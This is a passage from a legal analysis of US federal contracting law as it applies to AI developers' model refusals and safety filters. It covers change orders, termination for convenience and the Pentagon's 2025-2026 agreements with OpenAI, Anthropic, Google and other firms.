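Stopping work is risky under the standard clause as well. If the developer refuses to retrain and a court later decides that the order was within scope, the developer is in breach. The Court of Claims recognized in *Allied Materials* that a cautious contractor will often carry on for this reason. Doing so doesn't forfeit the contractor's argument, because under *Air-A-Plane* a contractor that asks for an equitable adjustment can still claim a cardinal change later.

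As one faster route, a developer could ask the Court of Federal Claims to declare that the officer had no power to order the retraining. In the Federal Circuit's *Alliant Techsystems, Inc. v. United States* (1999), a contractor disputed its obligations under an option that the Army had exercised. The law firm Holland & Knight (1999) presented the decision as a way out of the contractor's dilemma, because the Court of Federal Claims can declare what the contract requires before the contractor has finished the disputed work and added up its losses. That court doesn't have to grant a declaration, though, and on rehearing the Federal Circuit confirmed that Alliant had to keep working while its claim was pending.

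The duty to proceed also gives an officer some leverage under a commercial contract. The officer can't order the developer to remove a filter as a change, but could decide that the contract already requires the removal, for example under an "any lawful use" term. Refusing to comply would then be risky for the developer, even if the officer's decision is wrong. A developer can reduce this risk by having the contract state that its filters are part of the product.

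Relief usually comes in money because the boards have little power to order anything else. In 2025 a security contractor asked the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals to reinstate a contract the government had terminated, and the board held that it had no jurisdiction to do so. Mondaq's *And the OsCDAr Goes To* explains that the boards can grant only the relief that the Court of Federal Claims could, and that court can't issue injunctions under the Contract Disputes Act. A board presumably couldn't order an agency to restore a filter either. The developer may recover its costs, and lost profits if the breach prevented it from performing. Money is fine for a manufacturer of smoke generators, which mainly wants to be paid, but it is a poor remedy for a developer that objects to what the model will do, because the agency could have used the altered model for years before the money arrives.

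### Reading a missing clause into the contract

The government might try to avoid the need for consent by arguing that the contract already contains the term it wants, even though nobody wrote it in. Courts sometimes accept this argument under the *Christian* doctrine, which is named after a contractor.

In 1958 the Army decided to deactivate Fort Polk in Louisiana, where a large housing project was under contract. The claims in *GL Christian and Associates v. United States* (1963) exceeded $5 million and included profits the builders had expected to earn. Procurement regulations required a clause allowing termination for convenience, which would have ruled out those profits, but the contract had none. On rehearing, in *G. L. Christian and Associates v. the United States* (1963), the Court of Claims confirmed that the clause was part of the contract as a matter of law and again refused the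 lost profits.

The Federal Circuit explained the modern test for reading a missing clause into a contract in *K-Con, Inc. v. Secretary of the Army* (2018). The clause must be mandatory, and it must express "a significant or deeply ingrained strand of public procurement policy". K-Con's contracts for a laundry building and a communications shelter did not mention the bonds that construction contractors must provide. The court read the bond requirement in because a statute had imposed it since 1935 and an earlier one dated from 1894. It also rejected K-Con's argument that the doctrine reaches only administrative clauses. A term about how the government may use an AI system is therefore not excluded just because it is substantive.

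The government would still have difficulty persuading a court to treat an "any lawful use" term as mandatory. If only a memo requires the term, as with the Pentagon's, the government has to explain why an instruction to its own officials is as binding on a contractor as a published regulation. It would have a stronger case with a class deviation, such as the Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 1*. A court might accept a class deviation as mandatory, especially if it prescribes exact wording.

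The second part of the test is the bigger obstacle. A policy from 2026 has had little time to become ingrained, and for commercial products it conflicts with an older policy. The Federal Circuit's *JKB Solutions and Services, LLC v. United States* (2021) quotes a statute under which commercial contracts should contain, as far as practicable, only clauses that carry out laws or executive orders or that fit standard commercial practice. The standard practice among AI developers is to restrict what their customers may do. An executive order could supply the legal basis for the clause, but the policy would still be new.

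A court is even less likely to read the term into an older contract. In *K-Con*, the court read the missing clause into the contracts as of the day of award, and a requirement adopted in 2026 wasn't mandatory when a 2025 contract was signed. Even if a court did read the term in, it might permit lawful uses without requiring the model to comply.

The doctrine can also help contractors. If an agency left the written-agreement rule out of a commercial contract, the developer could ask a court to read it into the contract. The agency would argue that the rule isn't mandatory because officers may tailor it. But K-Con lost after making a similar argument about the bonds, whose amount the officer could reduce.

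### Acting as a government instead of a customer

The sovereign acts doctrine is the other way the government can change how a contract works out without the contractor's consent. The government is both a customer and a lawmaker, and it isn't liable when one of its public and general acts disrupts its own contract. In an early Supreme Court case, a buyer of government silk lost money because a federal railroad embargo delayed delivery until prices had fallen. He couldn't recover his loss, since he would have had no claim against a private seller held up by the same embargo.

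In *Conner Bros. Construction Company, Inc. v. Pete Geren, Secretary of the Army* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that an order affecting a single contractor can still be a sovereign act, for which the government doesn't owe damages under the contract. Conner was building a headquarters for the Army Rangers at Fort Benning. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Rangers' commander shut it out of the compound for 41 days so that its workers wouldn't see the unit preparing to deploy. Conner sought $137,744 for most of the delay and argued that the order had singled it out. The court ruled against Conner because the effect on its contract was incidental to a broader purpose, and the Army had gained nothing as a customer by keeping it away.

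By that reasoning, an order telling one developer to remove its refusals would almost certainly not qualify. The order would target the contract, and the government would gain a product it hadn't bought. The court distinguished Conner's case from "change of heart" cases, such as one in which the Forest Service ended a timber contract because it anticipated environmental damage. The court also noted that the government can be liable even when its act serves the public interest.

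An order aimed at one company could qualify if it had a different purpose. If an agency's security office disconnected a developer's model after intruders stole the developer's passwords, the order would resemble the one in *Conner*, but disconnecting the model because the developer wouldn't waive its usage policy would be closer to the timber case. Officials could describe either order as a security measure, so a court would have to examine the evidence to tell them apart. A law that prohibited every AI company from blocking certain requests would be a much stronger candidate, because it would also apply to companies with no government contracts.

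The government must also show that its act made performance impossible or impracticable. The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals considered this requirement in *The Haskell Company* (2025), where the Navy had closed a base in the Bahamas to a builder for about a year during the pandemic. The board rejected the builder's claim for the cost of being unable to work on the base, but did not reject its claim for work it might have done elsewhere. Likewise, disconnecting a model from a classified network wouldn't excuse the agency from paying for the same model on an unclassified one.

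The doctrine is only a defense against a claim for money. It may excuse the government for disrupting a contract, but it doesn't give a contracting officer the power to make a developer retrain anything. That power would have to come from the contract or a statute.

### The European rule

European Union law has more detailed rules on the competition question. Under Article 72 of Directive 2014/24, a public buyer generally has to run a new procurement if a change is substantial, meaning that it makes the contract materially different in character. A change is substantial if it would have attracted other bidders or let another bid win, a test close to the reasoning in *Wiltel*. It is also substantial if it shifts the economic balance in the contractor's favor or considerably extends the contract's scope.

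The directive has numerical limits that American law lacks. For goods and services, a buyer may make a change worth less than 10% of the original price without further analysis, if the change also falls below the EU's procurement thresholds and doesn't alter the overall nature of the contract. Unblocking profile requests for $30,000 would easily pass, but retraining for $3 million would need another exception. The most useful exception covers changes of any value that the original documents provided for in "clear, precise and unequivocal review clauses", again if the contract's overall nature stays the same. A buyer could use such a clause to list which refusals it may later want removed and how the price would change. However, Article 72 doesn't let the buyer impose the change. The contract and national law determine whether the developer has to agree.

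## Ending the contract instead of changing it

An agency that can't order a developer to retrain its model can usually stop buying the model. Most federal contracts allow termination for convenience, which means the government may end the contract even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The government pays for the work done so far and for some of the costs of stopping, but not for the profit the contractor expected to make on the unfinished work.

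### What the government pays when it leaves

The Department of Energy's copy of the commercial clause, FAR 52.212-4(l), lets the government end the contract "or any part hereof, for its sole convenience". The contractor must stop work immediately. The government then pays it part of the contract price, in proportion to the work already done, plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. The contractor must prove those charges using its standard record-keeping system, and it isn't paid for costs it could reasonably have avoided.

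For other fixed-price contracts, the standard clause (FAR 52.249-2) bases payment more on costs. The government pays the contract price for finished work it has accepted. For unfinished work, it pays the contractor's costs, a reasonable profit on them, and the cost of settling with subcontractors. Contractors have had a year to submit a settlement proposal. A proposed rule would shorten that period and make government audits of settlement proposals optional, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*. Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026) dates the proposed rules to June 23.

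A contractor can be paid very little under the commercial formula. A company called ACLR audited Medicare drug payments in return for 7.5% of whatever it recovered. It had found about $314 million in possible duplicate payments for 2007 when the agency told it not to send demand letters, and it claimed $23.5 million in fees. In *ACLR, LLC v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit held that ACLR's share of the contract price was zero because it had not yet collected anything. ACLR also couldn't prove further costs, because it offered a mass of documents and after-the-fact estimates instead of organized records. An AI developer that charges per closed fraud case would run the same risk, and any developer should track its costs by customer.

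The court later treated the agency's instruction as a termination, although neither side had called it one at the time. Under this doctrine, called constructive termination, the agency had not breached the contract. The doctrine has limits. In *JKB*, the Federal Circuit refused to apply it because the commercial termination clause didn't cover that contractor's contract. In *Maxima Corp. v. U.S.* (1988), the same court didn't let an agency reclaim money by announcing, a year after the work had ended, that it had terminated the contract.

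The rule that the government does not owe lost profit when it ends a contract comes from wartime buying. A private buyer who cancels an order normally owes the seller the profit on it, and the government once did too. But the government had no reason to keep buying weapons after a war, and in the 1870s the Supreme Court accepted that the Navy could stop work on steam machinery and settle with the contractor for the work already done. Termination clauses spread during the two world wars and reached most civilian contracts by 1967. They give the government a right to cancel at a known price, where cancelling would otherwise be a breach. In theory, a contractor can charge more for accepting that risk.

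### How far the power reaches

The best-known attempt to limit the power to terminate for convenience arose from a dispute over gopher control. In 1973 a company called Soledad won a contract to maintain the grounds of six Navy housing projects near San Diego. It priced pest control at $500 a call because the contract described the work so broadly that a call could be expensive. The Navy needed only gopher control, and gave that work to a competing bidder with a lower price. Soledad offered to do it for $35 a call, but received no calls and went bankrupt. A board held that the Navy owed nothing because it could have terminated the pest control item for convenience.

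In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Court of Claims ruled for Soledad's former president, who had taken over its claim. According to the lead opinion, a contract needs a real promise from each side, and the government promises nothing if it may end the contract whenever it likes. The government could therefore terminate only if the circumstances or the parties' expectations had changed since award, and here the Navy had known about the lower price from the start.

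Only three of the six judges joined that reasoning, and later courts abandoned it. The Federal Circuit's *Krygoski Construction Company, Inc. v. United States* (1996) involved a $414,696 contract to demolish an abandoned Air Force site in Michigan. Before demolition began, the Army Corps of Engineers learned that the floor tiles contained asbestos and estimated that removing it would add about $320,000. The contracting officer considered this a cardinal change, ended the contract and held a new competition, in which Krygoski came sixth. The trial court awarded Krygoski about $1.46 million, including lost profits. The appeals court reversed because the officer had a reasonable basis for the decision, even though the estimate was about four times too high. The court confined *Torncello* to cases in which the government signs a contract with no intention of keeping it.

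If retraining a model to remove its refusals would go beyond what a change order can do, an agency can follow the example of *Krygoski* by ending the contract and inviting bids for a model without them.

In *Securiforce International America, LLC v. United States* (2018), the Federal Circuit applied the same approach to a commercial contract. Securiforce had agreed to deliver fuel to eight sites in Iraq. Within weeks, the Defense Logistics Agency dropped two sites because fuel from Kuwait needed a trade waiver that could have taken four to six weeks. The trial judge found an abuse of discretion because the contracting officer had not made the decision herself. The Federal Circuit disagreed because the commercial clause gives the choice to "the Government", not to a particular official.

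A department head can therefore decide to end a commercial AI contract and leave the contracting officer to issue the notice. Under the standard fixed-price clause, termination depends on whether "the Contracting Officer determines" that it is in the government's interest. A contractor under that clause has a somewhat better argument that the officer must decide personally, though the officer may still take advice.

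Today a contractor has to prove bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion. Bad faith generally means a specific intent to injure the contractor, and courts presume that officials act honestly. The law firm Peckar & Abramson describes the required proof as clear and convincing evidence of an improper motive. For abuse of discretion, courts consider whether the official acted in bad faith, how reasonable the decision was, how much discretion the official had, and whether the decision violated a statute or regulation.

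Contractors rarely meet this test. Inside Government Contracts' *Recent Decision Reiterates the Limits on Terminations for Convenience* (2014) uses a dispute over security services in Iraq to remind contractors that the government's discretion "is not boundless". One contractor won in *Bowles* (2019), where the Court of Federal Claims found bad faith and awarded the balance of the contract's value. Another won in a case described by Holland & Knight (2010), where a board repeated that the government may not terminate just to get a better price for work it still needs.

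Several contractors have recently survived the first stage of such a case. In *Danziger v. United States* (2026), the Court of Federal Claims let people who had worked under contract for the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) sue over mass terminations, citing officials' hostile public statements about the agency. The judge rejected the "peculiar notion" that a contracting officer's misconduct is immune if it follows orders from above. In May the court certified a class of more than 1,000 workers, according to Mealey's *Class Of More Than 1,000 USAID Contract Workers Certified In Suit* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Sand Point Can Claim Animus Caused Army Corps Order Termination* (2026) describes a similar ruling about a $33 million barracks renovation, and Setty's *Judge Says $53M DOD Fuel Contract Suit Can Proceed* (2026) reports one about fuel for Djibouti. None of these rulings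 found that an agency had acted in bad faith. In *Danziger*, for example, the judge had to assume the workers' allegations were true.

### Ending a contract over a refusal it requires

Suppose the schedule of services in the benefits agency's commercial contract requires the model to decline to profile named private individuals. A new head of the fraud unit wants those profiles. The contractor won't agree to drop the requirement, so the contracting officer terminates the contract for convenience.

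The agency would argue that it now needs something different. The contractor can refuse to do different work, but that right doesn't guarantee that the agency will keep the contract. In *Krygoski*, the Federal Circuit quoted an earlier decision under which the contracting officer's choice to terminate is "conclusive" unless there is bad faith or clear abuse of discretion, so courts don't consider whether termination was the best option.

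The contractor would answer that the agency knowingly asked for this refusal and is now punishing the contractor for providing it. The rule that changes need both signatures gives a contractor little protection if the agency can end the contract whenever the contractor refuses a change. This would be a strong argument under the lead opinion in *Torncello*, because nothing has changed except the agency's mind. Since *Krygoski*, the contractor must also present evidence about the agency's intentions.

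The agency would probably win on these facts. The contractor's chances would improve if emails from before the award showed that officials had accepted the refusal only to get the contract signed and planned to abandon it, or if officials had written that they wanted to make an example of the company. Buying a replacement model that writes the profiles would support the agency's explanation, while buying one that refuses the same requests but costs 30% less would suggest that the agency wanted a better price.

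### Default and expiry

Termination for cause, also called termination for default, requires that the contractor failed in some duty. A contractor that keeps a refusal its contract requires hasn't failed, so the agency can't terminate for cause. The agency generally can't do so either if the contract doesn't mention the refusal and the contractor never promised to remove it. It could if the contract required the model to answer the requests, or if a developer's update weakened a refusal that the contractor had promised to keep.

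Under the Department of Energy's copy of Part 12, the officer must warn the contractor of the problem in a cure notice before terminating for cause, unless the only problem is late delivery. The government may also terminate for cause if the contractor fails to give adequate assurances that it will perform. For instance, if a developer announces that it will retire the only model that meets the contract, an officer could ask the contractor how it plans to continue.

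A default termination is much worse for the contractor than a convenience termination. The government owes nothing for work it hasn't accepted and can seek damages, and the contracting officer reports the termination to a federal database on contractors' performance and integrity. An agency that improperly terminates for default risks much less. The Congressional Research Service (2015) explains that such a termination typically becomes one for convenience, so the agency usually pays only what it would have owed had it terminated for convenience in the first place.

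The agency may be able to stop buying without terminating the contract. If the contract runs for one year with four optional years, the government can let it expire after the first year and owe nothing for the other four. A blanket purchase agreement, which works like a charge account with a supplier, binds the government only for the orders it places.

A requirements contract like Soledad's is different because the buyer promises to buy everything it needs of a certain kind from one supplier. If the benefits agency had promised all its file summaries to one contractor, it couldn't quietly send the awkward files to a rival model with fewer refusals. It would have to terminate that part of the contract, or hope a court would later treat the diversion as a termination.

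### A $12 million subscription that ends after five months

Suppose the agency pays $12 million for a 12-month commercial subscription that provides the same service every month, and terminates it for convenience at the end of the fifth month. The figures in this example are invented.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Service before termination | 5/12 of $12,000,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Reserved computing that the contractor can't cancel or resell | Remaining commitment | $350,000 |
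| Ending a support subcontract | Cancellation fee | $80,000 |
| Preparing the settlement | Staff and accounting costs | $20,000 |
| Total | | $5,450,000 |

If the agency has been paying $1 million a month, it owes another $450,000. If it paid the whole price in advance, the contractor has to return $6.55 million.

The contractor loses the remaining $7 million of the price. If serving the agency for those seven months would have cost $5.6 million, its net loss is $1.4 million. It could recover that amount only by proving that the termination was a breach, for example because the agency acted in bad faith.

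Setup work complicates the calculation. Suppose the contractor spent $1.2 million before launch on configuring and testing the model's refusals, and planned to recover it evenly over the year. Seven twelfths of that, or $700,000, would have been recovered in the seven months cut off by the termination. The standard fixed-price clause covers such initial costs. Under the commercial clause, the contractor would have to argue either that it had done more than five twelfths of the work or that the $700,000 is a charge resulting from the termination. The agency would reply that the cost came from launching the service, not from ending it. The contractor could avoid this dispute by pricing setup as a separate item that the agency accepts and pays for at launch.

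### When the headline number is a ceiling

Other transaction agreements often have large ceilings. According to Tillipman, in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year prototype agreement with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, and it doesn't show how much the government has committed.

In a hypothetical agreement with the same $200 million ceiling, the government has ordered a single $10 million task and the developer has done 40% of it. If the parties copied the commercial termination formula, the developer would receive $4 million plus its reasonable charges. It would have no claim to the other $190 million, because the government never promised to spend it. The government could therefore pay more to end the $12 million subscription than to end this agreement, even though the agreement's announced value is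 nearly 17 times as large.

An other transaction has a termination formula only if the parties negotiate one. If they didn't, the government could rely on a view GAO has expressed that its power to terminate "rests like a mantle" over every government contract. But according to the history in *Krygoski*, stopping a contract without a termination clause was a breach, and the developer could then claim its expected profit on the $6 million of unfinished work. The government would also struggle to have the missing clause read into the agreement under the *Christian* doctrine, because the procurement regulations that require the clause don't apply to other transactions.

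### The contractor's way out

Contractors have no matching right to terminate for convenience. *Maxima Corp. v. U.S.* says the concept "serves only the government" and describes it as an exception to the usual rule that a contract binds both sides. A contractor that stops work early because it dislikes how the agency uses its model is in default, and the agency can buy a replacement and seek the extra cost from the contractor.

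The contractor has a defense if the government materially breached the contract first. If the license prohibits profiling and the agency profiles people anyway, the contractor could stop work and argue that the breach released it. This is risky, because a court might find the breach too minor or read the license differently. Securiforce raised this defense after the government terminated the rest of its contract for default, and lost because the court found that the government hadn't breached.

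A supplier that might object to a use needs an explicit right to end the contract, such as the one OpenAI says it has in its Pentagon agreement. In a commercial contract, this right belongs in the schedule of services rather than the license, because the duty to keep working during a dispute outranks the license. It also helps if the right doesn't depend on proving a violation. A term that lets either party end the subscription on 90 days' notice leaves less to dispute than one that lets the contractor leave if the agency misuses the model.

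Even a good exit term has limited value. Tillipman points out that withdrawing the technology can't undo a use that has already happened. She also cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until there was a replacement. If the agency has a copy of the model on its own machines, the contractor may have the right to end the license but no practical way to enforce it.

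### Leverage without authority

The government already uses the threat of termination to obtain changes it can't order. In April 2026, agencies began adding a clause about contractors' diversity, equity and inclusion practices to contracts. Morgan Lewis' *Gov Con Update* (2026) explains that agencies were to make every effort to add it to existing contracts by July 24, with the contractor's agreement. If a contractor declined, the contracting officer could consider whether the contract still met the agency's needs, which might lead to termination for convenience.

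An agency could use the same procedure for an AI system's refusals by proposing a bilateral modification that removes them and mentioning that it might otherwise end the contract. The contractor can still decline, in which case the refusals stay as they are until the contract ends. Termination stops the work but doesn't entitle the agency to an altered model or to continued use of the old one.

In the subscription example, the contractor would compare the $1.4 million margin it stands to lose with the cost of agreeing to the change. If loosening a filter costs $30,000, it has a strong financial reason to agree. If the agency wants a $3 million retraining job and won't pay for it, the contractor is better off losing the customer, unless it expects several renewals. The agency also has to consider that it would need to run a new competition and go months without a tool its investigators rely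 on. Where GSA's AI clause applies, the right to suspend use adds to the pressure on the contractor.

A contractor that signs under threat of termination could later plead duress, but it would probably have to show that the termination would have been in bad faith.

The power to terminate part of a contract comes closer to a power to change the system. Suppose the contractor provides a safety filter as a separately priced line item. The agency could try to terminate that item alone, much as the Defense Logistics Agency dropped two of Securiforce's eight sites, and the contractor would have to stop running the filter. The contractor could object that the agency is redesigning the remaining service, which requires the contractor's agreement. The objection would be stronger if the license allowed use of the model only with the filter on. A developer that wants its filter to stay in place should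 include it in the price of the model and describe the two as one product.

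## What AI companies and the Pentagon agreed in writing

An agency that wants a model without a particular refusal has to agree on terms with a developer. The Pentagon's deals with AI companies since 2025 are the best evidence of what such terms look like. The first deals were other transaction agreements, so nearly all their terms were negotiable. Only fragments of the texts are public, and some of those come from a company defending its own deal.

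### The 2025 prototype agreements

OpenAI signed first, in June 2025. A month later, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Each of the four awards had a $200 million ceiling, according to CDAO (2025). HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a database of federal awards, shows that the Pentagon initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about 1% of the ceiling, and that the parties later extended the agreement by a year to June 2027.

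*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of heavily redacted documents that the news site The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The documents cover all four agreements and some later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". All four also agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon.

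When OpenAI (2025) announced its first agreement with the Pentagon, it described mostly administrative work, such as improving health care for service members, and said all uses had to be consistent with its usage policies. It didn't specify whether that meant the policies of June 2025 or any later version.

Anthropic's limits are better documented because of a court case. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 the usage policy for military work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still banned mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the scoring system couldn't block anything.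 These facts describe the military's use of Claude through partner companies' platforms, so they are only indirect evidence of the July 2025 agreement's terms. Google and xAI have disclosed less, and neither answered The Intercept's questions about its contract.

In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to remove limits like these. He gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. According to a law firm's summary on LexBlog, the department had not yet released the wording. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this phrase can reasonably cover filters and trained refusals as well as contract terms.

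### A request for "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released documents seems to show the Pentagon trying to buy a model that rarely refuses. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that an expanded version of OpenAI's agreement, numbered P00003, required OpenAI to deliver "Mission Models", which the agreement defined as models designed for national security work that have "minimal refusal rates".

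It is disputed whether OpenAI ever accepted this. A separate form shows that both sides agreed to an expanded P00003 on February 6, 2026. OpenAI says that the released document is an earlier draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the department agreed to remove it. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and after some days wrote that it was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesman then denied that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI. However, The Intercept had requested only signed documents, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

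Since both parties now give the same account, the document is better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted than of what OpenAI promised. Any promise would have been hard to enforce because the passage gives no number. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also describe a model like Claude Gov, which refuses less but still has limits.

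### OpenAI's February agreement, phrase by phrase

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed a version that covers classified networks. OpenAI hasn't named the type of contract, but it appears in The Intercept's documents as an update of the 2025 prototype agreement, so it is probably still an other transaction. OpenAI has published two paragraphs of it and two sentences added in March. Everything else the public knows about its terms comes from the company's descriptions or from redacted pages.

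The first paragraph lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", as long as the use is consistent with the law, "operational requirements", and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The requirement to follow the law adds nothing to "lawful", and the department presumably decides what its operations require. Only the protocols could give OpenAI a say, but the published text doesn't identify them or their authors. Tillipman concluded in Washington Technology that this wording gives OpenAI no independent right to forbid a lawful use.

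The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department could narrow this limit by changing its own policy, unless a law or regulation also required human control. The surveillance limit forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which leaves room for monitoring with some constraints. Repeating existing law in a contract still has some value. Tillipman points out that OpenAI generally couldn't sue over a violation of somebody else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could treat the violation as a breach of its own agreement.

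The published text freezes at most one of these rules as of signing, although OpenAI claims they are all frozen. The dated directive on autonomous weapons appears in a sentence about testing, while the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The intelligence paragraph refers to "applicable" directives, which most readers would take to mean the ones in force when the system is used. It cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act "of 1978", but the year is just part of the name of a law that Congress has amended many times. If the other rules are also frozen, an unpublished clause must freeze them.

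The March additions followed a public backlash over surveillance. On March 3, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the wording but hadn't formally signed it. In September OpenAI told The Intercept that its restrictions, including the one on mass domestic surveillance, are in the signed agreement.

Under the first new sentence, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Suppose an analyst asks the system to map a foreign officer's contacts, and the answer includes detailed profiles of 40 Americans. The department could argue that it intended to study the officer and that the profiles were a by-product. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" might make the whole ban ineffective unless the agreement defines domestic surveillance or has a procedure for handling such by-products.

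The second new sentence is stronger because it records the department's understanding that the ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with purchased personal data. American agencies have often treated buying such data without a warrant as lawful, so the sentence appears to exclude a use that "all lawful purposes" would otherwise allow. The department could still argue that the ban goes only as far as the law does, because the first sentence opens with "consistent with applicable laws". But that isn't the natural reading, because it would leave the reference to purchased data with little purpose.

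OpenAI also reports that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, won't use its services without a new agreement. That would give OpenAI a veto, since it would have to sign any new agreement. But this assurance appears in the company's summary, not in the contract language it quotes.

OpenAI also says it has "full discretion" over its safety stack, its name for the layers of technical and human controls around the model. The quoted contract language doesn't mention filters, classifiers or a safety stack. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that hours before the deal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government would let the company build its own safety stack and wouldn't force it to make the model do a task the model refuses. In Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*, he repeats the second point after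 the signing. These statements are consistent, but they all come from OpenAI. The February 27 document has a section called "System Oversight" that might show whether the company has this discretion, but the government blacked out all of it.

### When a filter blocks a lawful use

Tillipman asks which term prevails when OpenAI's safety stack blocks a lawful use. The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT won't help prioritize targets for drone strikes. Tillipman's question would arise if, on a classified network, a planner with legal authority asked the system to rank targets for a human commander and one of OpenAI's classifiers blocked the request.

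The department would rely on its right to use the system for all lawful purposes, and would argue that a classifier OpenAI updated last week is not a "well-established" protocol. OpenAI signed seven weeks after Hegseth's memo, so it knew what the department meant by lawful use.

OpenAI would reply that "may use" only gives permission, and that the same sentence makes this permission subject to safety protocols. OpenAI could also cite the negotiations. If the department did ask for minimal refusal rates and then dropped the demand, a court that found the agreement ambiguous might be reluctant to interpret it as granting that demand.

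The published wording gives OpenAI a somewhat better argument for keeping filters that were already running when the department signed than for adding a new classifier that blocks work the system had been doing for months. A clause that gives either side the final decision would override both arguments.

Even if the department is right, the planner doesn't get an answer, because OpenAI operates the filter and an other transaction agreement doesn't automatically oblige the company to keep performing during a dispute. A court probably wouldn't rule until long after the strike.

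### Google's agreement and the May announcements

Google's agreement for classified work, reported in late April 2026, seems to resolve the conflict in the government's favor. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* says the agreement permits use for "any lawful government purpose", citing a report by The Information, a technology news site. The Jerusalem Post reports that Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* quotes a term that denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

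Google hasn't published the text of its deal, but one of its employees described it in similar terms. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who spent two months trying to prevent the deal, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that its limits on use were "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

Of the publicly reported terms, the one on filters deals most directly with who may change a system's safety behavior after signing. Google has in effect agreed in advance to help with requested changes. The reported wording covers settings and filters, so refusals trained into the model's weights may survive, as they would have under GSA's March draft. The word "help" might also leave Google some say over how it makes a change and how long it tests the result. None of these accounts identifies the official who may request a change. If any military user can do so, the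 Pentagon has given up the protection of having one accountable person sign for changes.

On May 1 the department announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (xAI's parent company), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and the startup Reflection. The official statement used the phrase "lawful operational use". According to a New York Times story carried by the Miami Herald, the department said the companies had accepted "any lawful use".

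| Agreement | Permitted use | Who controls the filters | Who may change them | Developer's exit rights | What is undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Military work, except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Claude Gov's monitoring can't block requests | Unknown | Unknown | How the July agreement words these limits |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Uses consistent with OpenAI's policies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Which version of the policies applies |
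| OpenAI, February and March 2026 | All lawful purposes, except deliberate domestic surveillance | OpenAI, by its own account | OpenAI, by its own account | May end the agreement if the government violates it, by its own account | The oversight section and the text on Mission Models |
| Google, April 2026 | Any lawful government purpose | Probably Google | Google, when the government asks | Unknown | Who may ask, and whether Google may decline |
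| The other six companies, May 2026 | "Lawful operational use" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly all terms |

Biddle found no oversight section in the released documents on Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that the companies' agreements lack one, because the government had not yet released those covering classified networks.

### Written limits and control of the servers

Anthropic's written limits were clearer than those OpenAI accepted, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, whereas OpenAI runs the filters. Tillipman finds it ironic that the Pentagon objected to a private company constraining the military and then signed a deal that may let another company do so through software.

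The government mainly worries about depending on a vendor. Defense officials feared that Anthropic might raise questions at critical moments about how they were using its technology, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), which Anthropic denies. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) took a similar concern seriously, noting that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The district court found that Anthropic worked promptly with its partners and the government to fix this. That is reassuring for a health agency, but a military commander may not have time to wait for a vendor to cooperate.

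The Pentagon had this problem with equipment long before AI. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope's discussion of military AI contracts, cites a 2006 government report on aircraft such as the C-17 and F-22. The armed services had failed to secure rights to some of the technical data, which limited how they could maintain the planes. To avoid the same problem with AI, department guidance from August 2025 has officers negotiate the rights they need to modify and upgrade a system.

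Tillipman suggests that the government accepted OpenAI's structure because it removes the risk of a company disabling the system in the middle of an operation. That may be true of the contract's wording, which leaves interpretation largely to the government, but it is much less clear for the filters. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* notes that cloud deployment makes a system easier to control, or to cut off, if something goes wrong. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company can interrupt a task in a way Anthropic says it can't.

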